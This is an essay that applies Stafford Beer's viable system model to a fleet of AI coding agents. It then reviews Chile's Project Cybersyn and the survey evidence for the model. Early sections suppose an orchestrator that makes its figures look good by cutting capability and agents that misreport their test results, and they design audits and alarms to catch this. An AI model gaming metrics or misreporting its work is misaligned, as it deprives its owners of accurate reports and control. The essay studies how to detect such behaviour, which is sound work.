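Suppose an agent completes 12 changes a day, could complete 24, and could reach 36 with better tools. Its productivity (actuality over capability) is 0.5, its latency (capability over potentiality) is 0.67, and its performance (actuality over potentiality) is 0.33. If the company then moves it to a cheaper language model that could manage at most 15, and it still completes 12, its productivity rises to 0.8 although it does no more work. Latency falls to 0.42, which shows that the productivity gain came from lost capability. Beer had in mind managers who made their figures look good by running down the firm's abilities, but latency would work just as well for detecting an orchestrator that did the same.

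Beer expected System 2 to hunt aimlessly without System 3. Agents would keep adjusting to one another with nothing directing the overall result, so each might finish its own task list while a release that needs work from three of them is delayed.

Routine reports have a fixed form and contain only what their designers thought to include, so Beer gave System 3 an audit channel, System 3*, for looking directly at the work. He described this channel in the appendix as sporadic and "high-variety", meaning that an auditor goes in now and then and can look at anything.

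In the fleet, a separate agent or a person could choose one change at random from each agent every day, read the full record of how the agent made it, and rerun the tests on a clean machine. If an agent misreports its tests in one change out of five, and the auditor always spots a false report, five audits have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of catching at least one. Ten audits raise the chance to about 89%. The auditor reports to the orchestrator and gives the agent no orders. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer put such audits under the local supervision of the division's own managers. A designer who suspects agents may hide things should leave out this local supervision.

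Beer counted six channels that hold the units of an organisation together: two for command, one for coordination, one for audit, one for the direct flow of work between units, and one for the connections through their shared surroundings. His first axiom of management states that the variety the units produce equals the variety these channels absorb. Designers can't use this equality to size a channel until they decide what to count, but it does suggest that when a channel is missing, its load goes elsewhere. A fleet without System 2, the coordination channel, should therefore show more direct orders from the orchestrator and more clashes in the code.

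### The alarm

Beer called his alarm signal algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It lets people in System 1 call directly on those in System 5. In *Brain of the Firm* the signal passes through filters at Systems 3 and 4, though short descriptions usually say it bypasses everything in between. These filters must follow set criteria, so that System 3 can't absorb an alarm as a routine problem. The people who receive the signal must attend to it and decide on the remedy themselves.

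Beer thought most organisations had such an alarm but set its threshold so high that they acted only when the emergency was nearly over. He also thought nobody could design a response in the middle of a crisis, so a separate programme had to be ready to take over, as a spacecraft switches to a different guidance system near the end of its voyage.

Any agent could page both owners immediately if, for example, it found customers' card numbers in a log file. A filter could merge duplicate alarms, but the orchestrator could not close any of them. The crisis programme might stop all new changes, withdraw the agents' passwords, restore the last good version of the shop and preserve the records. The threshold for an alarm can also be too low. If each of the 20 agents raises one false alarm a week, the owners get almost three a day and will probably start to ignore them.

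### Outlook and policy

System 4 looks outwards and ahead. Beer thought it was a fiasco in most firms, because the people who did market research, planning and operational research worked under different bosses and nobody read their reports. He thought it must include a model of the firm itself, since planners without one don't know what they are proposing to change. He also wanted its plans to "continuously abort", meaning that planners should keep replacing them as news comes in.

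In the fleet, one agent could do this work with an owner, who would give it part of each week. They would track new versions of outside software, security warnings, changes in the law and customers' complaints, and test responses on a copy of the shop. They might report weekly, or immediately if something was urgent. System 4 can propose a change and organise it once System 5 has agreed, but it does not assign daily jobs.

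System 5 sets policy and decides what the organisation is for. It also balances System 3, which manages the present, against System 4, which plans for the future. *Brain and Strategy*, which Beer quoted, warned that without constant exchange between the two, System 3 focuses too narrowly and System 4 speculates too freely. Beer's axioms express the balance more formally by requiring System 4 to match the variety that System 3 leaves over, and System 5 to deal with whatever remains after that.

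Suppose the company that handles the shop's card payments will shut down its old interface in 60 days. System 4 proposes assigning agents to start the move to the new one, while System 3 proposes assigning every agent to the 200 bugs waiting to be fixed. Before the owners decide, System 3 should estimate how many bugs would go unfixed during the move, and System 4 should find out how late the move could safely start. The owners then settle only what is still in dispute. They might assign four agents to the move for a month, though the axioms don't determine whether four is the right number.

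Beer expected System 5 to collapse into System 3 if System 4 is missing. People at the top have usually been promoted from running operations, so when something goes wrong there, they step in to fix it and never return to their own job. He compared the result to a decerebrate cat, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan. In the fleet, an owner who used to be a programmer might spend weeks fixing search bugs by hand while the 60 days run out.

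Beer also tried to show how fallible people at the top could reach reliable decisions. He imagined nine advisers who are right 70% of the time, three deputies who are right 80% of the time and a boss who is right 90% of the time. If the correct answer is "yes", and the deputies and the boss each say yes only when all three of their subordinates independently do, the boss is right less than 2% of the time. If everyone talks freely across the ranks and repeats their advice, Beer put the chance of error at a third of 1%.

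That comparison is heavily biased toward free discussion, because it requires everyone in the strict hierarchy to be right but counts the discussion group as failing only if all four seniors are wrong. Beer also treated three messages from the same adviser as independent evidence. Copies of one language model are likely to share mistakes, so a designer who replaced the owners with a panel of copies could not expect anything like Beer's figure.

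### When an agent runs its own agents

Recursion is Beer's claim that every viable system contains other viable systems and belongs to a larger one, all with the same structure. Suppose the payments agent starts four sub-agents. It is still one unit of the fleet's System 1, but it now needs all five functions itself at the next level down. The sub-agents carry out the operations, and a shared list of claimed files coordinates them. The payments agent divides its budget among them, reruns some of their tests as an audit, checks the card company's announcements and decides what its assignment requires.

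In the appendix, Beer told readers to treat the units below the level under study as black boxes. The orchestrator would therefore give the payments agent a budget and hold it accountable for the results, without giving orders to the sub-agents. But alarms need a separate route to the owners. If a sub-agent finds the leaked card numbers and can tell only the payments agent, the warning may go no further.

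The amount of analysis grows quickly with each level of the organization. Beer's example of a corporation with six divisions of six companies each takes 43 charts, though he allowed analysts to chart a difficult or typical unit instead of every one. The fleet would need one chart for itself and 20 for its agents, plus more for any sub-agents.

Taken literally, Beer's recursion theorem also implies that the fleet isn't viable, because it requires every viable system to contain another. Beer was happy for the series to continue down to cells and molecules, but a software fleet has a lowest level. A sub-agent that makes one call to a language model and stops contains no viable system, so by the theorem it isn't viable. The payments agent is made up entirely of such sub-agents, so it isn't viable either, and by the same reasoning neither is the whole fleet. A designer can still adopt a weaker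 version of Beer's claim and repeat the structure wherever a unit has parts that need managing.

### What should go wrong when a function is missing

Beer's account of these failures implies a prediction for each function.

| Take away | What should rise | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's authority over its component (System 1) | Delay, and poor decisions about local details | Hours spent waiting for approval; orders that the orchestrator later withdraws |
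| Coordination (System 2) | Agents undoing one another's work | Edits that agents reverse and then restore; direct orders from the orchestrator |
| Internal control (System 3) | Missed joint goals despite good local results | Late releases in weeks when most agents met their own targets |
| Audit (System 3*) | The gap between reports and facts | Planted faults that agents wrongly report as fixed |
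| The algedonic signal | Delay before a person learns of a serious fault | Minutes from the first sign to an owner's response |
| Outlook (System 4) | Breakdowns that outside notices had made foreseeable | Failures after announced changes; owners' hours spent on routine repairs |
| Policy (System 5) | Swings between present and future work, or lasting neglect of one | Weekly shifts in budget; disputes still open after a week |
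| The five functions inside an agent that runs sub-agents | The same failures one level down | The same counts among its sub-agents |

Most of these predictions would not surprise an engineer. For example, an engineer would expect people to hear of faults later when there is no alarm. The prediction about owners' hours is less obvious, because it links the loss of a planning function to a change in how the people at the top spend their time. The prediction that the orchestrator will issue more orders when coordination disappears is also less obvious.

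The best test of the model is whether removing each function causes its own kind of failure. A general fall in performance would be poor evidence, since removing almost any working part of a system makes something worse. An experimenter could switch off coordination in some fleets and audit in others, keeping the tasks and total computing budget the same. Reversed edits should rise mainly in the fleets without coordination, and false reports mainly in those without audit. If both failures rose equally in both groups, that would count against the idea that the two functions do separate jobs.

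The experimenter would have to check that the agents had not replaced the missing function themselves. Beer found that most successful examples of System 2 were unofficial, and agents without a coordination channel might leave each other notes in the code. Beer predicted the direction of each effect but not its size or how soon it would appear, so the experimenter would also have to set a minimum effect size and a time limit beforehand.

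### What Beer left open

Beer claimed that his five functions, working together, are necessary and sufficient for viability, the ability of a system to maintain itself. He accepted that nobody can prove a model and that the proper standard is whether evidence could show it to be false. Some of his other statements make his own model very hard to test this way. In *Brain of the Firm* he held that all viable organisations already have this structure, and that there is always a System 4 even if its work is scattered and nobody recognises it. He could call an organisation that survives in poor shape barely viable, as he did with universities and hospitals. If an organisation with all five functions dies, its surroundings may have changed too much. Beer pointed out that a person in a box without air will die, and that nobody revises the idea of viability because of it.

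Each of these replies is reasonable, but anyone who accepts all of them after a test can explain away any result. A tester must therefore decide in advance which parts of the fleet perform each function, what changes in its surroundings the fleet should withstand, and what counts as survival.

The boundary is also a choice. If it encloses only the agents and the orchestrator, the fleet has no System 5 unless the orchestrator acts as one. Including the owners adds a System 5, so the same software then meets the model's requirement. Beer called such boundaries arbitrary and held that no interpretation of his model is correct, though some are more useful than others and some are wrong. He ran into this problem himself in Chile, where he took President Allende to be System 5 and Allende told him it was the people.

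Survival is harder to define for software than for a firm. If the company replaces all 20 agents with a newer model overnight and the shop keeps working, the fleet has presumably survived, since Beer cared about what an element does rather than which element does it. But he defined viability as the capacity for independent existence, and few owners want agents that can keep themselves going against their wishes. Thomas reports that the systems theorist Werner Ulrich objected that the viable system model lets a system control itself but not set its own purpose, which comes from outside. This is a serious objection to how the model treats workers, but it describes roughly what the owners of an agent fleet need. They could define survival as six months in which customers can search and pay, through at least two major changes in outside software, with the owners able to redirect or stop the fleet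 at any time.

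## What happened when Chile tried to manage its economy this way?

In Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government tried between 1971 and 1973 to run its nationalised industries on Beer's viable system model. The historian Eden Medina (2006) reconstructed the project in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* from Beer's papers and interviews with people who had worked on it. Beer added his own account to the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*. Medina and Beer disagree about how much of the system ever worked.

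### Too many factories

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Workers sometimes seized factories against his wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in the first year had been on its list. The government sent each one an interventor, a manager it chose. The parties in the coalition split these posts equally, whether or not they had competent people to fill them, and some workers refused to take orders from an interventor from another party.

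CORFO, the state development agency, had to manage all this. Its general technical manager, Fernando Flores, was 28 and had come across Beer's books while working for a team from Beer's consultancy. He wrote to Beer in July 1971. Beer arrived on 4 November, and by the evening of 12 November he had a plan and Allende's approval for it. Under the plan, a first version was due by 1 March 1972.

Beer's argument was mainly about delay. He reckoned that governments in the most advanced countries got their economic figures about nine months late, so their decisions no longer fitted the state of the economy. Medina puts the lag for Chile's statistics at six months. Beer proposed to collect figures from every nationalised factory daily, but Chile's state computer agency, ECOM, could spare him time on only one mainframe.

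### The four parts

Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and radio links. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how the team found 400 of these machines in storage, where they had sat since the previous government bought them. Team members sometimes won over factory managers by promising to install a machine for free. Each firm could send its figures to Santiago once a day.

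The second part, Cyberstride, was software that looked for unusual figures. Engineers visited the factories, charted how materials flowed through each one, and picked a few things to measure, including stocks of raw material, output at bottlenecks and the proportion of workers who were absent, which Beer used as a rough gauge of discontent. Medina says there were about five measures per factory, while Beer says there were ten or a dozen. The program turned each day's figure into Beer's ratios of actuality, capability and potentiality. It then estimated whether a change was a passing error, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend, and it became more sensitive whenever it detected a change. Beer had already settled on another method when the manager of his London programming team told him about a new paper on this one, and they switched the next day.

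Checo, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator that could project national income, inflation and foreign exchange years ahead. Beer wanted to feed it the factories' figures and rerun a ten-year forecast every day.

The fourth part was the operations room, a hexagon ten metres across with seven chairs in a circle and screens on the walls. Buttons in the arms of the chairs could call up any of 1,200 slides. Somebody had to change the two panels that displayed warnings by hand, because Chile could not afford the electronics to connect them.

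### How a warning was meant to reach the minister

Suppose output at a cotton mill falls well below its usual range. Cyberstride detects the change and warns only the mill's interventor. The engineers have already agreed a recovery time with the people who run the mill, say five days. If output is still out of range after that, the warning passes automatically to the committee for the textile sector. If the committee can't solve the problem either, the warning goes to CORFO's general management, and in principle it could reach the minister. Beer thought that would be a disgrace, because every level below would have failed.

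This procedure was Beer's algedonic signal with a time limit. It gave a competent interventor several days to deal with a problem in his own way, but a lazy, overconfident or corrupt one could not hide it for long, because the warning would go up the hierarchy automatically. Beer believed the right recovery time would give each factory as much freedom as the whole system could tolerate, and he called choosing it "designing freedom".

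The daily routine seems to have been different. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the enterprises' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO's telex room. The office did not notify the interventors or follow Beer's sequence of warnings. CORFO could therefore see a mill's bad figures before the interventor received any warning.

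### How much of it worked

The published figures for coverage are hard to reconcile, partly because they count different things.

| Date | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1972 | Measures that Cyberstride processed routinely | 30 | Beer |
| About October 1972 | Enterprises in the system | Roughly 60% | Beer |
| About October 1972 | Share of the nationalised economy using the system through the telex network | About 70%, or some 400 enterprises | Beer |
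| May 1973 | Nationalised industries in the system "to some degree" | 26.7%, or more than 100 | Medina |

Beer's percentages are much higher than Medina's, even though they refer to an earlier date. He may have counted every enterprise that could send messages, since he admits that the team had not yet calibrated the software for many of the measures. Medina's figure is safer to use because it comes from Allende's message to Congress, where the government is unlikely to have understated its achievement.

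The software was apparently doing little in the middle of 1972, since the thirty measures would cover only three factories at ten measures each. The programmers had to tune Cyberstride separately for each measure, and in May 1972 computer time was so short that they could tune only eight a week. At that rate, four hundred enterprises with ten measures each would have taken nearly ten years. The programmers later wrote programs to speed up the tuning, but a factory could evidently be in the system for months before the software did anything useful with its figures.

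The data also came later than Beer had hoped. Raúl Espejo, who managed the project in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". Staff had to keep reminding factories to send their figures. Processing on the first computer could take more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one.

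A few days is still a great improvement on six months, but it may have been too slow for Beer's warnings. If the cotton mill has five days to recover and its figures are three days old, the mill may have fixed the fault before the warning arrives. The sector committee could then step in to solve a problem that no longer exists, which is the mistake Beer had accused other governments of making.

Medina concludes that the telex network was the only part the government used regularly. The simulator remained an experiment. Beer wrote that the operations room was finished and in "experimental working order" on 10 January 1973, while Medina says it never became operational. Both may be right, since the room could have worked in demonstrations without the government using it to manage the economy.

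### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government's nationalisation plans. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and the country began to run short of food and fuel. Flores set up an emergency centre beside the telex room, with eight sections for transport, food and other needs, and similar centres in the regions. About 2,000 messages arrived each day, more than the staff could handle. Two of the project's senior people devised a filter, so that urgent messages got an immediate decision and the others were used to build a general picture of the situation.

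Officials learned from the messages which roads were open and where trucks and fuel were most needed. CORFO's executive secretary for energy credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against a strike by 40,000 drivers. According to Beer, one senior minister said the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without the cybernetic tools. The government survived, but Allende had to bring three military officers into his cabinet.

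The telex network clearly helped, but the contribution of Beer's model is much harder to judge. Flores and the people who ran the sections had been working with Beer's ideas for a year. As he would have advised, they spread decisions across regional centres and did not send every message to the top. But most governments with telex machines would probably have responded to a national emergency by setting up a central office, dividing it by subject and dealing with urgent messages first. Nobody can compare Chile with a similar country that used telex without Beer's model.

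The more elaborate parts of Cybersyn were little use in the crisis. The operations room was not ready, and Cyberstride monitored factories, whereas the strike affected roads and shops. Afterwards the government extended the telex network to ministries, the central bank and other agencies, but did not extend Cyberstride in the same way. Beer concluded that instant communication brings large gains quickly, and that the filtering can be fairly crude. This advice is useful but hardly depends on his five functions.

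The strike also exposed a gap in how Beer had applied his model. He had treated the state's factories as the operating units and distribution as only a link between them and their customers. In December 1972 he decided that he had combined two levels of recursion into one. He drew a new chart in which industry, distribution and local communities were three units of a larger system. He wrote that with this chart the team should have been able to predict the local supply committees that formed during the crisis. But he drew it after the committees had appeared, so although the model was flexible enough to account for them, its users had not predicted them.

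Truck owners struck again in August 1973. The network again helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the vehicles, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month.

### Failures that came before the coup

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died. Officers tried several times to understand Cybersyn, gave up and dismantled the operations room. The coup ended the project, but most of its problems predated the coup.

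When the team tested the simulator on national statistics, the results were poor. Beer blamed the figures, which were out of date by differing amounts. The figures probably were at fault, but the simulator could have been wrong too, and nobody could tell without better data. The team was reluctant to rely on the simulator's results. Beer did use them in one argument, against putting most of Chile's foreign earnings into the copper mines. The simulations suggested that the economy would change faster than the investment could pay off.

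Few managers took to the system. Tomás Kohn, who built models of textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by its central idea. He thought managers accepted the work as long as it gave them better tools for managing in the traditional way. The results were more encouraging at MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, found that the production figures motivated employees, and he used them as a basis for bonuses, but the company dropped the system when he left.

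Workers had even less to do with the system, though Allende had asked for their participation. The engineers were told to draw up the factory charts with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Medina found that most workers never knew the system existed. In the operations room, Beer chose large buttons over keyboards to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Medina points out that this design assumed that men would make the decisions and that "worker" did not include clerical staff.

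Beer saw part of this problem and wanted workers to model their own factories. By his account, workshops in two companies went well, but he estimated that spreading the method from company to company would take ten years. In October 1972 he proposed ten-day courses instead, for 60 people at a time, with most of the teaching on film. The team then ran into a shortage of 16 mm film and struggled to find the money.

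The model was also hard to apply. Espejo remembers the team asking whether a finance department could be a System 1, and whether quality control in a factory belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. *Brain of the Firm* did not answer these questions, so the team either asked Beer or inferred an answer from the book. Two competent engineers using the model as a design guide could therefore have put the same quality department in different systems and built different channels around it.

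Finally, Cybersyn measured production, while Chile's worst problems were increasingly inflation, hoarding, strikes and the loss of foreign credit. In Ashby's terms, the regulator could not distinguish most of the important disturbances or respond to them. After the October strike, Flores came to believe that even a finished Cybersyn could not have solved these problems, and he drew back from the project.

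Beer later gave a more general diagnosis of why Allende's revolution failed. He blamed "pathological autopoiesis", in which part of a system works to preserve itself at the expense of the whole it should serve. Davies (2026), who explains the idea in *the go of the thing*, thinks that people as different as Harold Wilson and Dominic Cummings could have applied Beer's pages on it to their own troubles in government. The idea is useful because it applies so widely, but for the same reason it explains little about Chile in particular.

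### The charge of control from the centre

The Chilean press discovered Cybersyn in early 1973. The magazine *Ercilla* wrote about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, refused to believe that Beer's team could have built it in a few months with Chile's equipment, and called the concept "beastly".

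The critics had some reason for suspicion. All the figures went to one computer in the capital, and Allende had said he would always favour a centralised economy. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa also invited Beer to build similar systems. He was dismayed, and warned in April 1973 that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if people took the system apart and used them separately.

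He defended the design by saying that it protected the factories. He would have preferred a small computer in each one, but Chile could not afford them. Each level of management was to receive only its own reports, and a higher level would learn the details only when the time allowed for recovery had run out. Factories helped to set those times. They could also have Cyberstride monitor measures of their own without telling anyone what the numbers stood for.

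These were real safeguards, but they depended on people following the procedure, and if Benadof's recollection is accurate, his office did not. The critics were closer to the truth about where the information went than about how much of it there was. "Big Brother" was a poor description of a system that received a few production figures, several days late, from about a quarter of the nationalised industries.

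Espejo defends Cybersyn differently. He concedes that the operations room displayed a lot of information but gave people few ways to send decisions out, which he attributes partly to the haste of the last months. But he argues that critics who dwell on the technology miss the project's great contribution, the viable system model. Similarly, he thinks a later project in Uruguay, which used a descendant of Cyberstride without much attention to the model, produced an information system instead of a means of balancing power between the government and companies. However, Chile tried out the model less than any other part of Cybersyn. The telex network got through a national emergency, while the division of authority meant to protect the factories was mostly not put into practice.

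A deeper criticism is about who decides the system's purpose. Thomas notes that many critics have called Beer's model hostile to human freedom, especially in reference to Chile. Ulrich's objection that the purpose comes from outside the system fits the Chilean case well. A workers' committee could negotiate how much its factory was capable of producing and how long it should have to recover from a setback, but the system gave it no comparable say in whether higher production was the right goal.

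Beer had an idea that might have partly answered this objection. He wanted to give samples of the public a meter with a knob that they could turn towards satisfaction or dissatisfaction while politicians spoke on television. The total would appear on a dial in the studio, where both the politicians and the viewers could see it. He preferred this to opinion polls because a government that writes the questions limits the answers people can give.

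The team tested ten meters during a lecture with about fifteen people, all friends from the project. The audience soon learned to rig the result, and some plotted to unsettle the lecturer by swinging between approval and disapproval. Beer also planned a factory trial, but the government fell before it began. Even from an honest reading, a minister would have learned only that people were unhappy and would still have had to guess what they wanted instead.

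### What the coup leaves open

The coup is poor evidence against Beer's model, because no arrangement of Systems 1 to 5 would have stopped the air force's rocket attack on the presidential palace. But the coup doesn't explain all of the project's problems. Flores had already pulled back by the end of 1972, and Kohn wrote his letter about the managers five months before the government fell. With more time, the team might have trained the workers and found better data for the simulator. It might equally have created more bureaucracy, as Kohn feared.

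Chile showed that a poor country could collect production figures from much of its industry within days, using old telex machines and a share of one computer. It also showed that such a network can be valuable in an emergency for which nobody designed it. But Chile's experience provides almost no evidence on whether timed warnings catch trouble early while leaving local managers free. Cybersyn's plan included that procedure, but the project's own computer office apparently did not follow it.

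Comparing the enterprises inside the system with those outside it would not have settled the matter either. The 26.7% of enterprises inside earned half of the sector's revenue, so on average each earned about 2.7 times as much as one outside. If those inside had recovered faster from setbacks, their size might have been the reason.

The team could have run a better test. Its July 1972 schedule brought the state corporations into Cyberstride at weekly intervals. If Beer had chosen the order at random, he could have compared corporations that joined early with those still waiting, counting how many days each took to bring a bad figure back into range. He could also have sent warnings to half of the interventors who had joined and withheld them from the rest. If both halves had recovered equally fast, Beer could have known before the end of 1972 that the warnings made no difference.

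## Has the viable system model been tested in organisations?

Most of the evidence for Beer's model comes from case studies by people who sell, teach or admire it. Researchers have also run a few statistical tests. The results of the largest test matched much of what the model predicts, but most of them would also fit almost any theory of good management.

### Cases reported by advocates

Beer listed applications in steelworks, a bakery, banks, railways, ports and several governments. All were paid consultancy, and nobody kept a systematic archive, so he compiled the list from memory and whatever records he had. In a guide for cooperatives that Metaphorum (2022) put online, Walker repeats Beer's claim to have demonstrated efficiency gains of 30% to 60%. Walker had hoped to ask a small business about the model's effects but was unable to. Without named firms or before-and-after figures, nobody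 can check the claim.

Later reports have the same weakness. *Five experiences with the viable system model* draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects by its author and colleagues at a management centre in St Gallen, Switzerland. Markus Schwaninger's *Design for viable organizations* (2006) reviewed a number of cases and found that they corroborated Beer's claim and showed the model's "enormous diagnostic power". Ten years later, Schwaninger and Christine Scheef acknowledged that a desire to convince others often lay behind such reports, and that they knew of no published account of a failed application.

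The lack of reported failures is a reason to doubt this record, because attempts to reorganise companies often disappoint, and few of Chile's factory managers took to Beer's system. If consultants write up only the projects that pleased their clients, even a useless method will accumulate a long list of successes. True successes are also hard to interpret, because a consultant who spends weeks asking staff what goes wrong may help a company whichever model he uses.

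Beckford (1993) argues for the model in his doctoral thesis but is more candid than most. He reports strengths and weaknesses from his work with a family car dealership and two other companies, including problems the model did not help with. However, he both applied the model and judged the results.

### A survey at a business congress

Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, tried to refute the model with a much larger sample. They gave a questionnaire to people attending a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, collected 349 completed copies and used 261. Most respondents were senior managers, chief executives or owners, and each described their own company or business unit.

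Schwaninger and Scheef asked forty questions about Beer's five functions and averaged the answers to give each function a score. They used organisational culture as a stand-in for viability, which they did not measure directly. Respondents placed their organisation on a five-box scale between each of 11 pairs of opposites, such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, moral and immoral, or modest and arrogant. Schwaninger and Scheef argued from earlier literature that the better culture in each pair helps an organisation last. They conceded that an immoral company might prosper for a while, but argued that its conduct would tend to harm it eventually.

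They then ran a linear regression, which estimates how the culture score changes with one function when the other four, and the organisation's age and size, stay the same. The paper labels its coefficients as standardised. If they are, a coefficient of 0.2 means that an organisation one standard deviation higher on a function tends to be 0.2 standard deviations higher on culture.

| Function | Examples of what the questions covered | All 261 organisations | The 80 with fewer than 50 people |
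|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Units' responsibility for their own profits and investments | 0.154 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | Regular meetings, mixed teams, shared values | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| System 3, including audit | Binding goals, allocation of resources, internal audits | −0.059 (not significant at 5%) | −0.190 |
| System 4 | Watching outside developments and adapting strategy | 0.131 | 0.092 (not significant) |
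| System 5 | Clear principles that everyone follows | 0.238 | 0.304 |

The five functions, together with age and size, accounted for 48.5% of the variation in culture. Organisations that scored higher overall on the five functions, or scored above 3 out of 5 on more of them, had better culture scores. Schwaninger and Scheef concluded that the study "strongly corroborates" the model, and that basing any organisation's design on it must be potentially beneficial.

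### One manager, both sets of answers

The same person rated the functions and the culture, so that person's attitude toward the company could by itself produce a correlation between the two. A proud manager will probably say that her company plans well and is open and adaptive, while a disgruntled one will rate it low on both. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledged this problem and recommended separate informants in future.

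The two sets of questions also overlap. The score for System 2 includes shared values, and the score for System 5 includes principles that all members follow and separate attention to long-term problems. The list of good cultural traits includes being coherent, moral and long-term oriented. Systems 2 and 5 had the largest coefficients, perhaps only because respondents answered similar questions in similar ways. The result for System 1 is harder to dismiss, since none of the cultural traits resembles a unit's responsibility for its own profits.

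Ratings of an organisation's culture also don't measure its survival. The questionnaire asked about growth and equity too, but the results were inconclusive. Schwaninger and Scheef set them aside because past finances are a poor guide to what today's structure will achieve. That reason is fair, but it also applies to culture, since a rating of today's culture doesn't show what happened to the organisation afterwards.

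The survey's respondents were chief executives attending a congress, so every organisation in the sample was still operating. The survey therefore could not show whether failed organisations had lacked any of the five functions, or whether some had all five and failed anyway. Both kinds of evidence are needed to test Beer's claim that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability.

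The regression is also unsuited to testing whether each function is necessary. It adds the functions together, so a very strong System 5 can make up for an absent System 2. If each function is necessary, nothing can make up for a missing one, and an organisation should do about as well as its weakest function allows. The study's closest test of this was of the prediction that uneven scores across the five functions would go with a worse culture, but unevenness made no significant difference.

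That failure matters more than the successes, because most theories of management would predict that companies with clear principles, good coordination and attention to the outside world have healthier cultures. The data supported neither the prediction about balance nor the idea that a separate System 3 must hold the units together, both of which are much more distinctive of Beer.

Schwaninger and Scheef explained the result for System 3 by suggesting that modern companies now handle central control through teams and networks that their questions did not capture. Yet they had just ruled out poor questions as an explanation, because they had derived them carefully from the theory. The survey may instead have been unable to separate the effect of System 3 from those of three other functions that it overlaps heavily with. On its own, a higher System 3 score went with a better culture, with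 a correlation of about 0.4. The coefficient turned negative only in the regression with the other functions.

The paper sorts organisations by how many strong functions they had, meaning functions that scored above 3, but the groups add up to 353, more than the number of questionnaires collected. Of these, 212 had no strong function. This looks like evidence that organisations can stay in business without one, although Schwaninger and Scheef took it as a hint that viability requires several functions. Alternatively, the scores may be misleading. System 3 averaged only 1.40, even though its questions covered routine matters such as sending accounts to head office.

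### Start-ups, Siemens and software projects

The other quantitative tests are smaller. Crisan Tran's *Assessing the Viable System Model* (2008), which grew out of her doctoral thesis, reported a test on start-ups. She could not confirm the predicted effect for every function, but could not reject the model as a whole. System 4, which she equated with strategic management, had the strongest effect. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, her survey produced 104 completed questionnaires, and the founders had great difficulty telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart. In a firm of six people, the same person probably does all three jobs.

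Schwaninger and Scheef also describe a 2005 thesis by Frost on communities of practice at Siemens, groups of employees who share knowledge about a common line of work. Frost found a strong correlation between Beer's functions and how long the groups lasted. Longevity is much closer than a rating of modesty to what Beer meant by viability. However, Schwaninger and Scheef considered the data too scarce to settle much.

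Software projects are perhaps the most relevant case for builders of agents. In *Quantitative analysis of viable systems model on software projects*, Puche Regaliza (2015) interviewed 40 of the 42 technology companies he approached in the Spanish region of Castilla y León about their latest completed project. He defined success by deadline, cost and quality. Systems 1 and 4 had positive, statistically significant effects on success. The estimated effect was positive for System 3 and negative for Systems 2 and 5, but none of these three was significant.

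Puche Regaliza suggested that these projects ran so smoothly that they needed little coordination, and that a strong but inflexible System 2 might even do harm. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the claim that System 2 is necessary. He nevertheless concluded that the data partially validated the model. He also warned that his statistical method is reliable only with large samples, and he had discarded many of his questions during the analysis.

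*Viable System Model structuring of success factors in software projects* (Puche Regaliza, Jiménez and Arranz Val, 2017) used what appear to be the same interviews, covering 38 separate projects, to build a formula for predicting success. The formula correctly predicted the outcome of 24 of the 38 projects (63.16%). If successes and failures were equally common, coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 14.

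System 4 is the only function that did well in all three surveys, though not consistently. Crisan Tran found it the most important function in start-ups, but it had no significant effect among the small organisations in Klagenfurt. Two of the surveys report how they handled Beer's audit channel, and neither tested it separately. Puche Regaliza counted it as part of System 3, and Schwaninger and Scheef did the same after failing to distinguish the two statistically.

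Empirical tests are rare in cybernetics generally. Puche Regaliza cites a 1996 review by Van der Zouwen, who found that only 12% of 44 cybernetic studies tested hypotheses against data.

### Purpose, power and conflict

Many academic critics object to the model on other grounds. The systems theorist Michael Jackson has written about it since the 1980s, including in *An Appreciation of Stafford Beer's 'Viable System' Viewpoint on Managerial Practice* (1988). He classed it as unitary and functionalist, meaning it assumes people share a purpose and explains each part by what it does for the whole. If a hospital's nurses and finance director disagree about night shifts, the model makes it natural to treat the dispute as a fault in coordination, when the nurses may understand the finance director perfectly and want more money.

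Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology is meant for situations in which people disagree about what an organisation is for but could still reach a compromise. Beckford reports that Jackson and Robert Flood recommended it for these situations, and Beer's model for those where people already agree on goals or can easily be brought to agree. Espejo, who had worked with Beer in Chile, advised consultants to settle the organisation's purpose with a method like Checkland's before drawing the five systems. This is sensible, but it means that consultants using Beer's model need a second method for one of the hardest parts of the job.

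In reply to the charge that the model serves autocrats, Beckford argues that an autocracy would not be viable for long, because the people at the top must share an identity with those who do the work. He cites the French and Russian revolutions. But the Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries, and if a collapse after that long still counts as support for his claim, the claim cannot be proved wrong.

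In *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, Espinosa (2025) argues that Beer and his followers have since addressed several of Jackson's criticisms, and that Jackson has become more supportive. She points to applications in politicised settings with many competing interests. These applications are good evidence that the model can be used where people disagree, but weaker evidence that it handles disagreement better than Checkland's method would, since that needs a comparison.

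### Could any organisation refute it?

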